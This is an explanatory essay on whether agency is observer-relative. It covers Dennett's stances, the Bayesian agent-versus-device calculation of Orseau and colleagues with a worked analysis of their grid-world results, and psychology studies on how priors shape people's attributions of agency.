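# Is agency relative to the observer? How prior knowledge and the cost of explanation decide whether a system counts as an agent or a device

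## What is it to describe a system as an agent or as a device?

An agent is something that acts to further a goal. People and other animals are the standard cases. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists also use the word for companies, cells, robots and programs. They disagree about how widely it applies, though hardly anyone uses it for a stone. Stones and people obey the same physics, so physics alone does not distinguish agents from everything else. One proposal is that whether something counts as an agent depends partly on what the observer already knows and how much work each way of explaining it would take. Agency would then be relative to the observer.

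Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018) put this proposal into mathematical form in *Agents and Devices*. A *system* here is something with a clear boundary that receives an input and gives an output at each time step. An observer can describe it as a *device* by stating directly how its outputs depend on its history, either with certainty or with some probability. An observer can also describe it as an *agent* by naming a goal and assuming that its outputs further that goal, at least approximately. The observer then uses the goal and a model of the surroundings to work out what the system ought to do next, and predicts that it will do it.

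Both kinds of description are used to predict the same outputs. Neither refers to consciousness or to what the system is made of. Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described in both ways. The observer then has to choose between them, and it is an open question whether that choice is more than a matter of preference.

### Dennett's three stances

The contrast comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used three terms instead of two. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. The player could take the *physical stance*, which means finding out the machine's physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of the incoming energy through to the reply. Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor", though it would work in principle. A player who knew the program could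 instead take the *design stance*, following the program's instructions and assuming that the machine works as designed. Or the player could take the *intentional stance*, treating the machine as a rational agent with beliefs (about where the pieces stand) and desires (to win pieces, to give checkmate), and expecting it to make the best move given the rules and aim of chess. Dennett thought that the intentional stance offered a human player the best hope against the strongest programs of 1971, which had grown too complex for even their designers to predict from the design.

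The stances differ in how much one assumes. A prediction from physics covers breakdowns as well as normal operation. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that nothing has broken, and someone who takes the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. These assumptions save a great deal of work. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, this shortcut fails and one has to predict its behaviour from physics.

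In the same essay, Dennett sets out the intentional stance as a procedure. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. People do this constantly and with little effort. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go toward the cheese, without having studied mice in mazes.

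Orseau and colleagues drop the design stance in a footnote and treat the device description as the counterpart of the physical stance, but the two correspond only loosely. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is true of a thermostat with a metal strip and of one with a chip, and it stops being true when the thermostat breaks. Design-stance predictions behave the same way. But Dennett thinks of a design in terms of what the parts are for, and a mapping from inputs to outputs has no parts. A device in the 2018 sense is therefore any system whose outputs an observer predicts without mentioning a goal, which is not quite the same as a physical object or a designed one.

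### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

The simplest of the three examples that Orseau and colleagues take from Dennett is a stone falling along a parabola. An observer could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but that gives no reason to expect a parabola, since many other paths also reach the ground. Building the parabola into the goal would fix this, but the description would then contain Newton's mechanics plus a wish. Newton's mechanics alone predicts the path just as well and is shorter to state, so the device description is better.

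A thermostat is harder to classify. We can describe it as a device that starts heating whenever the temperature falls below the setting, or as an agent that acts to keep the temperature close to the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the border between the two classes.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives an intentional explanation of a thermostat: it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted the room at 65 and believed that closing the switch would warm it. He then considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. He does not find it credible that physiology would reveal anything that these movements share and the animal's other movements lack. The explanation "It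 is after food" does identify something they share. A thermostat has one response to one kind of input, so naming its goal does not connect any behaviors that its mechanism leaves unconnected.

Writers on agency have never agreed on which systems are agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) reports that some count even thermostats and guided torpedoes. Others insist that such things only behave in some ways as if they were agents.

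AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent than as a device. This DeepMind program, which beat the European Go champion by five games to nil, combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. One of these networks, the policy network, takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, found that without any search ahead their networks still played at the level of leading programs that simulated thousands of random games. On its own, the policy network is as reactive as a thermostat, because it only turns the current position into a move. Yet a full device description of it would consist mostly of a very long list of numbers, the network's weights, in no apparent order, whereas the agent description is "it wants to win at the game of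 go".

That sentence is short partly because the reader already knows Go or can look it up. A full version would have to include the rules, which still take far less room than the weights. A short description can also be hard to use. Someone who knows that the network aims to win still has to find the winning move. Dennett had noted the same difficulty with his chess computer, where the method may not work for a player who is worse than the machine at finding good moves.

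The agent description also doesn't describe the network's insides or its history. Silver and colleagues trained one policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved another through self-play, with the goal of winning. "It wants to win" is a fair summary of how either one plays. A reader who thinks a real agent must contain something like a plan will find this the least convincing example, because the description would fit the network equally well if it contained no plan.

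### Probability and length

Orseau and colleagues use probability to compare such descriptions on one scale. The *prior* of a hypothesis about the system is the probability the observer gives it before seeing any behaviour. Its *likelihood* is the probability it gives to the behaviour actually observed. Its *posterior* is the probability the observer should give it after seeing that behaviour. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying the hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses.

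Suppose that a toy robot moves left or right along a track with a lamp at the right-hand end. On the agent hypothesis it is trying to reach the lamp, and it moves right nine times in ten. On the device hypothesis it moves either way with equal probability. The observer has met many such toys and knows that one in five is a lamp-seeker. The robot now moves right three times running. The agent hypothesis gives this a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the device hypothesis gives it 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so

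$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{three moves right})=\frac{0.2\times 0.729}{0.2\times 0.729+0.8\times 0.125}\approx 0.59$$

After three moves, the observer has gone from 20 per cent to 59 per cent. The same moves would take an observer who started at 50 per cent to 85 per cent.

Few observers have a stock of similar toys from which to read off their priors. One substitute is *description length*, the number of bits (zeros and ones) that it takes to state a hypothesis in some fixed language. The observer gives a hypothesis of length ℓ a prior weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Each extra bit then halves the weight, and a hypothesis that takes 13 bits to state starts out eight times less probable than one that takes 10. Bayes' rule does not require this. It is a way of turning a taste for simple explanations into numbers, and the numbers depend on the language. (Dennett would later make brevity of this kind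 the mark of what he called a real pattern.)

On this scale, the list of weights for the Go network starts at an enormous disadvantage because it is so long, and only a much better fit to the observed moves could make up for it. The description of the stone as having a wish is short enough, but it spreads its probability over many paths that the stone never takes, so its likelihood is low.

### What "relative to the observer" can mean

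The idea that such verdicts depend on the observer is older than Dennett's stances. Alan Turing applied it to intelligence in *Intelligent machinery*, a 1948 report that was not published in his lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. He wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. Two people may therefore judge the same object differently because one of them has found out the rules it follows.

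Turing's remark is about what people *regard* as intelligent. He leaves it unclear whether someone who finds out the rules has discovered that the object was never intelligent, or merely no longer has a use for the word "intelligent". The same question arises for agency, because "observer-relative" can mean at least three things.

According to the evidential claim, whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on the observer, but observers with different evidence may reasonably disagree about it. Two doctors with different test results can likewise disagree about whether a patient has a virus. Dennett uses the virus to illustrate the view that having a belief is a plain internal matter of fact. If one observer has opened the toy robot and found a lamp-seeking program while another has only watched it move, they will give different probabilities that it is an agent. The gap should narrow when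 they pool what they know.

The practical claim is that different descriptions are useful to different observers. Dennett calls the choice of stance "pragmatic" and says that one person can switch between stances without inconsistency, taking the intentional stance as the chess computer's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. He later gives the example of an electrician who worked out how to protect a water pump on the principle that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. The principle served him well, though he presumably did not think that lightning has wants. Since a description can be useful without being true, someone who believes in a hard fact about agency can accept the practical claim and keep that belief.

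The constitutive claim is much stronger. It holds that there is no fact about agency beyond how a system behaves, how it works inside, and which descriptions serve which observers. Asking whether the system is an agent would then be like asking whether a person has style, another of Dennett's comparisons. The natural reply is that it depends on what you're interested in. Two observers with identical evidence could give opposite answers, and neither would be mistaken.

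The constitutive claim does not follow from either of the others, so it needs a separate argument. Even if there is a fact about whether a system is an agent, we would expect observers with different evidence to disagree about it, and the usefulness of calling the system an agent could still vary.

Dennett's position is hard to classify. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of someone trying to explain and predict it, and he declined to say that such systems really have beliefs. Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), infers that any object counts if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. On this account, the observer's strategy seems constitutive of being an intentional system. But in *True Believers* Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" which one can discern only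 by adopting the strategy. On this later view, the observer must adopt the strategy to see the pattern but does not determine whether the strategy succeeds.

In the central sentence of their 2018 paper, Orseau and colleagues write that whether to categorise a system as an agent or a device is observer-relative, because it depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on "how efficiently they can apply each explanatory stance". This does not settle which claim they mean either. Taken alone, the part about knowledge, for which they cite a 2011 study by Chambon and colleagues on how people use sensory evidence and prior knowledge to understand actions, fits the evidential claim. The part about efficiency is most naturally read as practical. Their conclusion suggests another reading. Since every physical system can be described in both ways, they ask "subjectively how much sense it makes" to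 call it an agent. Yet they report the answer as a probability that the system *is* an agent, and it is not obvious what this probability refers to if both descriptions are always available.

McGregor returned to the subject six years later with colleagues, and they treat talk of goals and beliefs as an optional perspective that an observer can take. They want a theory of the sense in which even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, and they stay neutral on whether a "true" agent would need something more. They regard the mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two kinds of explanation of the same behaviour, and deny that these are "two competing hypotheses". This differs from the 2018 calculation, in which the two descriptions do compete because the probabilities of agent and device must add up to one.

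## How can an observer calculate which description fits better?

The toy robot on its track was an easy case because the observer had only one agent hypothesis and one device hypothesis to compare. An unfamiliar system could be pursuing any of several goals or following any of a very large number of rules. To judge whether it is more probably an agent or a device, the observer has to compare all the agent hypotheses with all the device hypotheses, without knowing which hypothesis in either class is correct.

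### Working backwards from actions to a goal

Part of the problem is easier. If we already know that something is an agent, what is it trying to do? Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, answered this by running a model of planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. In *inverse planning*, the observer starts from what the agent did and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal:

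$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, surroundings})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, surroundings})\times P(\text{goal}\mid\text{surroundings})$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula leaves out the usual division by the sum over all the possible goals.

The first factor on the right depends on what an agent with a given goal would do. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent incurs a penalty for every step until it arrives, so a rational agent takes the shortest route. Their agents are only roughly rational, and the probability of a move is proportional to e<sup>βV</sup>, where V is the move's expected value and β measures the agent's consistency. An agent with a high β nearly always picks the best move, while one with a lower β makes more mistakes, though still small ones more often than large ones.

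In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with an obstacle and three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. While the dot was on the shortest route to both goal A and goal B, they rated those two about equally. Once it had passed the obstacle and taken a step toward one of them, the viewers were no longer in doubt. The best-fitting inverse planning model gave ratings very similar to theirs throughout. In another experiment, 23 people watched a dot reach its goal and then judged which route it would take from a different starting point. Their answers had a correlation of 0.96 with a model that allowed for one stop along the way, and about zero with a model in which the agent always heads straight for a single goal.

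The instructions told these viewers that scientists had filmed members of an intelligent alien species, each moving toward a goal, so the viewers didn't have to decide whether the dot was an agent. Baker and colleagues point out that their models also assume the dot is an agent, whereas people outside the laboratory often have to work out whether something is one. They sketch a two-level model that would do this. At the upper level, the observer decides whether the motion is intentional, animate but not intentional, or inanimate. At the lower level, the observer looks for the best specific explanation of each kind, such as a particular goal.

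The method that Orseau and colleagues published nine years later has this two-level shape, with two kinds of explanation instead of three.

### Averaging over everything the system might be

Mathematically, each device d is a function that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible next output. Its likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigned to the outputs that actually occurred.

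The observer doesn't know which device is the right one, so the next step is to take a weighted average of the likelihoods over the whole class. The weight w<sub>d</sub> is the prior probability of device d among devices, and the weights add up to one. Writing x for the inputs and y for the outputs observed so far, we get

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_{d} w_d\,d(y\mid x)$$

Statisticians call such an average a *mixture*. M<sub>d</sub> is the probability of the observed outputs, given only that the system is a device of some kind. A similar average over agents gives M<sub>g</sub>, the probability of the same outputs given only that the system is an agent of some kind. Orseau and colleagues give each class a prior of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

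$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}$$

An observer with a different prior would multiply the odds M<sub>g</sub> : M<sub>d</sub> by the prior odds of agent to device.

Averaging over each class keeps the larger one from winning every time just because it has enough members to include one that fits almost anything. Suppose there are a thousand equally weighted devices, and one of them predicts the observed outputs with certainty while the other 999 rule them out. The device mixture then gives the outputs a probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that there are four equally weighted goals, and that an agent with one of them would produce these outputs one time in a hundred, while agents with the other three never would. The agent mixture gives the outputs a probability of 1 in 400. The outputs therefore favor "agent" by 2.5 to 1, even though the best device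 fits a hundred times better than the best agent. The average accounts for the fact that the observer could not have picked out that device in advance.

These probabilities soon become extremely small, so Orseau and colleagues report their negative natural logarithms, measured in *nats*. A lower figure means a better fit, and a description whose figure is 1 nat lower has its odds multiplied by about 2.7. For comparison, guessing blindly among four equally likely moves gives a figure of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per step.

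### What would an agent do next?

The agent mixture requires a probability for each output on the assumption that the system has a certain goal. Orseau and colleagues represent the goal by a utility function u, which gives the history so far a number between 0 and 1 at every step. They also need a model of the surroundings that gives the probability of each next input. With these two things, the observer can work out the value of taking action y after history h:

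$$V(h,y)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,u(hyx)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}V(hyx,y')\,\big]$$

Here hyx is the history h extended by the action y and the input x that follows it, and 𝔼 is a probability-weighted average over what might happen. The first term is the utility the system gets immediately, and the second is the value of whatever it does next. The discount factor γ is less than one, so later utility counts for less. The best actions are those with the highest value, assuming the system acts optimally afterwards. If the utility is 1 for reaching a certain place and 0 everywhere else, discounting makes arriving early better than arriving late, so the best actions are the first steps of the shortest routes.

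A perfectly rational agent would always take one of the best actions. Perfect rationality is a poor hypothesis because a single wrong step would have a probability of zero and would permanently rule out the agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent err. With probability 1 − ε it picks evenly among the best actions, and with probability ε it picks evenly among the others. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn from reward, call this an *ε-greedy* policy.

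The ε-greedy rule is cruder than the one Baker and colleagues used, because it treats all wrong moves as equally likely, whether they waste one step or ruin everything. But the observer only has to count how many moves were best and how many weren't, and note how many options there were each time.

The observer doesn't know ε either, and deals with it by averaging again, this time over every value from 0 to 1. If k of the T moves were best moves, the average is

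$$\int_0^1(1-\epsilon)^k\,\epsilon^{\,T-k}\,d\epsilon=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

where the bracket in the denominator is the number of ways of choosing k steps out of T. The observer multiplies this by one over the number of best actions at each step where the system took one, and by one over the number of other actions at each step where it did not. The last step is to average over the goals in the same way as over the devices.

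Suppose a walk has 24 steps, with four possible moves at each, one of them best. If the system always makes the best move, the probability of its moves, averaged over ε, is 1/25. With four equally weighted goals, the agent mixture gives those moves at least a quarter of that probability, or 1 in 100, so their negative log probability is at most 4.6 nats, compared with 33.3 for random guessing. Of the 4.6 nats, 3.2 come from not knowing how reliable the agent is and 1.4 from not knowing which of the four goals it has. If two of the 24 moves are wrong, the total rises to about 12.4 nats, still far less than for guessing.

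Averaging over the whole range of ε makes reliable avoidance of a goal count as weak evidence of pursuing it. The range includes values close to 1, at which an "agent" almost never does what would further its goal. Suppose a system avoids the best move toward the red balloon at all 24 steps. Describing its moves as those of an agent that wants the red balloon and nearly always errs takes about 31.0 nats, slightly less than guessing. The effect is small, and an observer could remove it by excluding values of ε so high that the system would do better by moving at random.

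### Six kinds of cell and four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid world, where a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four fixed balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. The method therefore classifies paths, and the triangle need not contain a program against which to check the results.

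Without errors, the agent class has four members, one for each balloon. A device's next move depends on the kind of cell directly ahead (wall, empty or one of the four colours) and its last move, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 situations. A rule without errors assigns one of the four moves to each situation, so the device class has 4<sup>24</sup> such rules, or about 280 trillion. One of them follows walls by continuing in the same direction until there is a wall ahead, then turning.

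Devices can also deviate from their rules. Instead of weighting the 280 trillion rules one by one, Orseau and colleagues average over all the ways of spreading probability over the four moves in each situation. This gives

$$M_d=\prod_{c}\frac{3!\;\prod_{i=1}^{4}T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

where T<sub>c</sub> is the number of times the triangle has been in situation c and T<sub>c,i</sub> is the number of times it then made move i. The formula is easier to follow one step at a time. The probability of move i in situation c is always (T<sub>c,i</sub> + 1)/(T<sub>c</sub> + 4). On the first visit, each move has a probability of one quarter. If the triangle has made the same move on all six earlier visits, the probability that it will do so again is 7/10. A device description therefore starts in complete ignorance and improves only when situations recur.

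The table gives the results for five paths. Orseau and colleagues used a richer agent class for a sixth, on which the triangle seems to change its goal halfway. The odds are e raised to the difference between the two costs. For the path to the magenta balloon, the agent description's cost is lower by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, so the odds in its favor are e<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 940 to 1.

| Path of the triangle | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Verdict at even priors |
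|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, about 290 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, about 110 billion to 1 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

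The device class fits circling well because the same few situations recur. The tightest loop on open floor has only four, and each always leads to the same move. For 25 steps of this loop, the formula gives about 18 nats, close to the reported figure, while guessing would give 34.7. The agent description does worse than guessing because a circling triangle gets no nearer to any balloon.

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, while the shortest route takes 36. Since a wrong move wastes two steps at most, at least 15 of the 66 moves must have been wrong. Yet the odds in favour of "agent" are about a hundred times higher than for the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. More generally, evidence accumulates with every step, so a long series of mostly good moves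 can count for more than a short series of perfect ones. The posterior therefore measures how confident the observer should be that something is an agent. It is a poor measure of *how much* of an agent something is, since it would rank the triangle that wandered above the one that went straight to its balloon.

The published results for wall-following give the negative logarithm of the agent's posterior as 17.24, but with costs of 20.09 and 45.55 it should be 25.46. (The figure for circling is also slightly off, at 19.40 instead of 19.47.) The device description still fits better, because even 17.24 nats would mean odds of about 30 million to one in its favor.

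It is less clear what that verdict tells us. Orseau and colleagues concede that one may be tempted to say of this triangle that "it wants to avoid walls", but reply that the temptation fades once we have the simple turning rule. That may be so, but they did not compare that rule with a wish to avoid walls, which is not among the four goals in their agent class. They calculated that the rule explains the path far better than a wish to reach one of the balloons, which few people would have doubted. As with the thermostat, the comparison with a wish to avoid walls could have been close.

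When the triangle moves at random, neither description helps to predict its moves. Guessing loses 138.6 nats over 100 steps, less than either class. An observer who looked only at the posterior, which is 92 per cent for "device", would miss this. Both classes can imitate random movement, because a device can give every move the same probability in every situation and an agent can err so often that its goal hardly matters (Orseau and colleagues found that an ε of about 0.6 fitted best). The two mixtures then differ mainly in how much each loses by not knowing the right settings beforehand. Odds of 12 to 1 would be a mild preference in any case, but here they give almost no information about the triangle.

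### The map and the cell ahead

In the general formula, both likelihoods depend on the same inputs x, but in the grid world they depend on different ones. Orseau and colleagues work out an agent's best moves from the triangle's position and the shortest routes on the complete map, including every wall and balloon, while the device rules use one cell and the last move. If the triangle moves up a corridor and comes to an opening on the right, the agent calculation shows whether the opening leads to the magenta balloon. A device rule has to treat that place like any other where the triangle has just moved up and the cell ahead is empty. Some of the 940 to 1 ratio must come from this difference in inputs.

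Letting the device rules depend on the row and column too would make the comparison more even. The device class would then contain an exact copy of every error-free agent that settles ties in a fixed way, since "take the shortest route to the magenta balloon" is equivalent to a list that names one move for each cell. But this would not help with a single trip. Every cell on a direct route is new, and each move on a first visit has a probability of one quarter, so the devices would predict the trip no better than random guessing. They would start to catch up with the agents only after the observer had watched several trips through the same cells. For the magenta path, giving the devices more information could well have made the result favor the agent description even more.

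So the agent description has both extra input and a procedure for turning a map and a goal into a move, even at a place where nobody has yet seen the triangle. The device class has no such procedure, so an observer using it has to learn each response by watching. One could say we should expect this difference, because people predict what Dennett's mouse will do from where the cheese is. If treating something as an agent means predicting it this way, a fair comparison has to let the agent description use the map.

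I don't think this fully answers the worry, because the calculation also assumes that the *triangle* has the map.

An agent that knows the layout of the grid walks straight to a balloon it can't yet see, whereas one that detects only the cell in front of it would have to search and could walk there directly only by luck. The general version of the method can describe the second kind of agent, because it allows an agent to be uncertain about its surroundings and update its model as it learns. The grid-world experiments don't include such agents, so their result for the magenta path applies only to the hypothesis that the triangle wants the balloon and already knows the way.

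False beliefs are harder for the calculation to handle. If a triangle wanted the magenta balloon but believed the balloon was at the other end of the grid, it would walk the wrong way, and the calculation would count nearly every step as an error. A person who knew about the false belief could predict the whole walk, but the ε-greedy model cannot, because it treats errors as independent and these all have the same cause.

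The short list of goals also matters for systems that have no particular destination. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes work by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues on agents that follow the *maximum occupancy principle*, meaning they try to cover as wide a range of actions and states as they can. Such agents can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, but their behaviour varies far more. In the grid world, one of them would wander past the balloons, and many of its moves would be wrong for any given goal. The observer could account for these moves by adding a utility function that rewards variety, but would have to think of it first. The general definition permits such a function because utility can depend on the whole history.

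### Do people judge in the same way?

Orseau and colleagues say they validated the approach on a simple and clear test domain, where their evidence was that the verdicts looked right. They describe their definition as mostly non-anthropocentric and add that it would be informative to see how far it matches human judgements, which they did not test.

There is some evidence that people compare whole classes of explanation. Baker and colleagues tested several classes of goal-directed model, including one in which the agent can change its goal and one in which it can make a stop along the way. For each experiment, they calculated the probability of all the animations together under each class. The class with changing goals gave the highest probability in the first two experiments, and the class with stops did in the third, by about 58 nats. Each time, that class also best matched what the viewers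 had said. We would expect this if viewers choose a kind of explanation by roughly the same calculation as the mixtures use. However, there were only three experiments, and every class in them assumes that the dot is an agent.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) makes the scenes more physical. Its model, SIMPLE, combines inverse planning with a physics engine, a program that simulates how bodies move and collide. SIMPLE infers what the figures in a scene want and how they relate to each other, for example whether one is chasing the other. Its inferences are closer to people's judgements than those of inverse planning without physics. The figures' agency is again built into the model, but the result is still relevant to the choice between agent and device. If a figure approaches a barrier and stops because it is too large to get past, we explain the approach by its goal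 and the stop by its size. People seem to use both kinds of explanation for the same movement, whereas the 2018 calculation assigns each whole path to one class or the other.

People also respond to cues that the grid world leaves out. The review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* reports that displays with two or more moving objects look more animate than displays with one, and the triangle is always alone. Baker and colleagues add that even young infants will treat an unfamiliar object as goal-directed from its appearance alone. Orseau and colleagues calculate only from inputs and outputs, so appearance could affect their result only through the prior, which they set at one half for every system.

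## How does what the observer already knows change the verdict?

Few observers would give every system an even chance of being an agent. Anyone would expect a dog, but not a doorknob, to have goals. In the 2018 calculation, this knowledge sets the prior probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. But what the observer knows also determines which goals and rules are considered and what the observer assumes about the system's surroundings. The published grid world results are detailed enough to work out how much each of these can matter, and a moderate change of prior matters least.

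### The prior as a head start

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the odds from the behaviour. In nats this becomes an addition, so a prior works as a head start for one of the descriptions. An observer who is 95 per cent sure beforehand that the triangle is an agent has prior odds of 19 to 1, which is a head start of ln 19, or 2.94 nats. On the random walk, the device description was cheaper by only 144.11 − 141.64 = 2.47 nats. The head start is larger than that, so the verdict changes:

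$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{random walk})}{P(\text{device}\mid\text{random walk})}=19\times e^{-2.47}\approx 1.6$$

After seeing the same hundred moves, this observer is 62 per cent confident that the triangle is an agent, while an observer with an even prior is 8 per cent confident.

The same head start does not change the verdict when the triangle runs in circles, because the device description leads by 19.47 nats. To call that triangle an agent, an observer would have to begin with odds of more than 290 million to 1 in favour of agency. When the triangle takes the straight path to the magenta balloon, a sceptic who starts with a 5 per cent probability that it is an agent finishes at 98 per cent.

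A strong prior can come from how a thing looks. *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) describes experiments in which infants of seven to ten months saw an object fly out from behind a screen. They expected to find a hand behind the screen if the object was an ordinary inanimate one, but not if it had fur, eyes and legs.

A system's earlier behaviour also affects the verdict, since the observer's posterior from one encounter serves as the prior for the next. Beier and Carey (2013) review studies in which infants watched an unfamiliar object beep in reply when an experimenter spoke to it. The infants then followed the object's "gaze" and treated its movement across a stage as directed at a goal.

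With adults, an experimenter can tell people what they are looking at. Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, showed people a photograph of a woman's face or a robot's face. Its eyes moved left or right or stayed still, and then a letter appeared on one side. People respond faster to a letter when a face has just looked toward it, and the size of this advantage shows how strongly they follow the gaze. The eyes pointed to the wrong side as often as to the right one, so following them didn't help people predict where the letter would appear.

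In the first experiment, with 23 people, the advantage was 14 milliseconds for the woman and 5 for the robot. Wiese and colleagues then showed the same pictures to 47 other people. Some believed a human was controlling the robot's eyes, and their advantage was 14 milliseconds with the woman and 15 with the robot. The rest, who believed the woman was a mannequin, had an advantage of 4 milliseconds with either face.

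Only the instructions can explain that difference. But Wiese and colleagues measured attention and didn't ask anyone whether the face had goals. A viewer who follows the eyes of a human-controlled robot may still regard the robot as a device and the human as the agent.

Telling people that something is a robot doesn't always change much. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave 90 students pictures and written descriptions of eight behaviours. 47 students saw a person performing them, and the other 43 saw a humanoid robot. The two groups gave substantially similar ratings of how intentional the behaviours were, although they differed somewhat in how plausible they found goals as an explanation. The written descriptions may have already supplied part of the interpretation.

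### Which goals are on the list?

The magenta path favours "agent" by about 940 to 1 partly because the observer considers only four goals, each with a quarter of the weight. Suppose a more open-minded observer gives equal weight to N goals, and only the wish for the magenta balloon fits the path. The weight of that goal falls from 1/4 to 1/N, so the odds become

$$e^{6.85}\times\frac{4}{N}$$

With about 3,800 goals the odds are even, and with more than that the observer should lean toward "device". That number is plausible, since a board of 62 by 62 cells has about as many possible destinations. But if every cell were on the list, other goals besides the magenta balloon would fit the path. A triangle whose goal is the cell just before the balloon makes the same moves up to that point, so its probability also counts toward "agent". The extra goals erase the lead of "agent" only if they are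 unrelated to the path.

Leaving out the right kind of goal can lengthen the agent description far more than including thousands of wrong ones. On another path that Orseau and colleagues tested, the triangle seems to head for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. An observer who assumes that an agent has one fixed goal must count much of this path as errors, whichever goal it is. The agent description then takes 92.14 nats, compared with 64.49 for the device description, and the odds are about a trillion to one for "device". If the observer allows agents to change their goals, the agent description takes only 30.30 nats, and the odds are about 700 trillion to one for "agent".

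Both observers know the same amount about this triangle, but they disagree about what agents are like in general. People in the experiments by Baker and colleagues also judged as if the moving dot could change its mind, so most viewers would probably side with the second observer.

The second observer assumes that at step t the agent drops its goal for another with probability 1/(t + 1). A single change at step 20 then adds about ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats, to the length of the agent description, but the moves after it count as good moves toward the new goal instead of errors in pursuing the old one. For an agent that never changes its goal, the assumption adds little, at most 4.6 nats over 100 steps. If the goal changed every few steps, each change would lengthen the description again, so the agent description is shorter than the device description only if changes are rare.

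Orseau and colleagues used this richer class only for the one path that needed it, which looks like choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data, but the margin is too wide for this to change the verdict. An observer who had given changeable agents a prior probability of one in a million would lose 13.8 nats and still favour "agent" by about 20. A stronger objection is that they allowed only agents to change. A device that could switch rules halfway might also have needed fewer than 64.49 nats to explain the path, but they didn't calculate that figure.

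### What is the system up against?

In the grid world, the observer knows the true map and assumes that the triangle knows it too. This assumption can matter a lot. The agent description of the roundabout 66-step walk to the blue balloon was 72.04 nats long, mostly because of the wrong moves.

Suppose another observer knows that the triangle has an out-of-date map on which a wall blocks the short way. On that map its 66-step route is the shortest, so every move is a best move. If there is only one best move at each step, the agent description takes about 5.6 nats, which is ln 67 for not knowing how reliable the triangle is plus ln 4 for not knowing its goal. Its lead over the device description grows from 11.5 nats to about 78. Even an observer who thought there was only one chance in a million that the triangle had the old map could shorten the agent description to 19.4 nats.

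An observer who is free to credit the triangle with any map could make many aimless walks look rational. To prevent this, the observer has to give each map a weight before the walk begins. If 100 cells could each be wall or floor, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible maps, and weighting them equally would impose a penalty of up to 69 nats on any one of them. That is slightly more than the gain of about 66 nats, although the actual penalty would be lower because many of the maps make the same route the shortest. The faulty map is a good explanation for an observer who has some independent reason to think the triangle has it.

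A system can also have a clear goal but be unable to move straight toward it. Zhou, Shen and Gao give the example of a leashed dog that moves erratically while chasing a cat. We easily see that the dog is after the cat. Yet in earlier laboratory studies, a moving shape looked less animate if it deviated from its course or if a line connected it to another shape. Zhou and colleagues propose that the shapes looked less animate because the deviations and connections made no physical sense.

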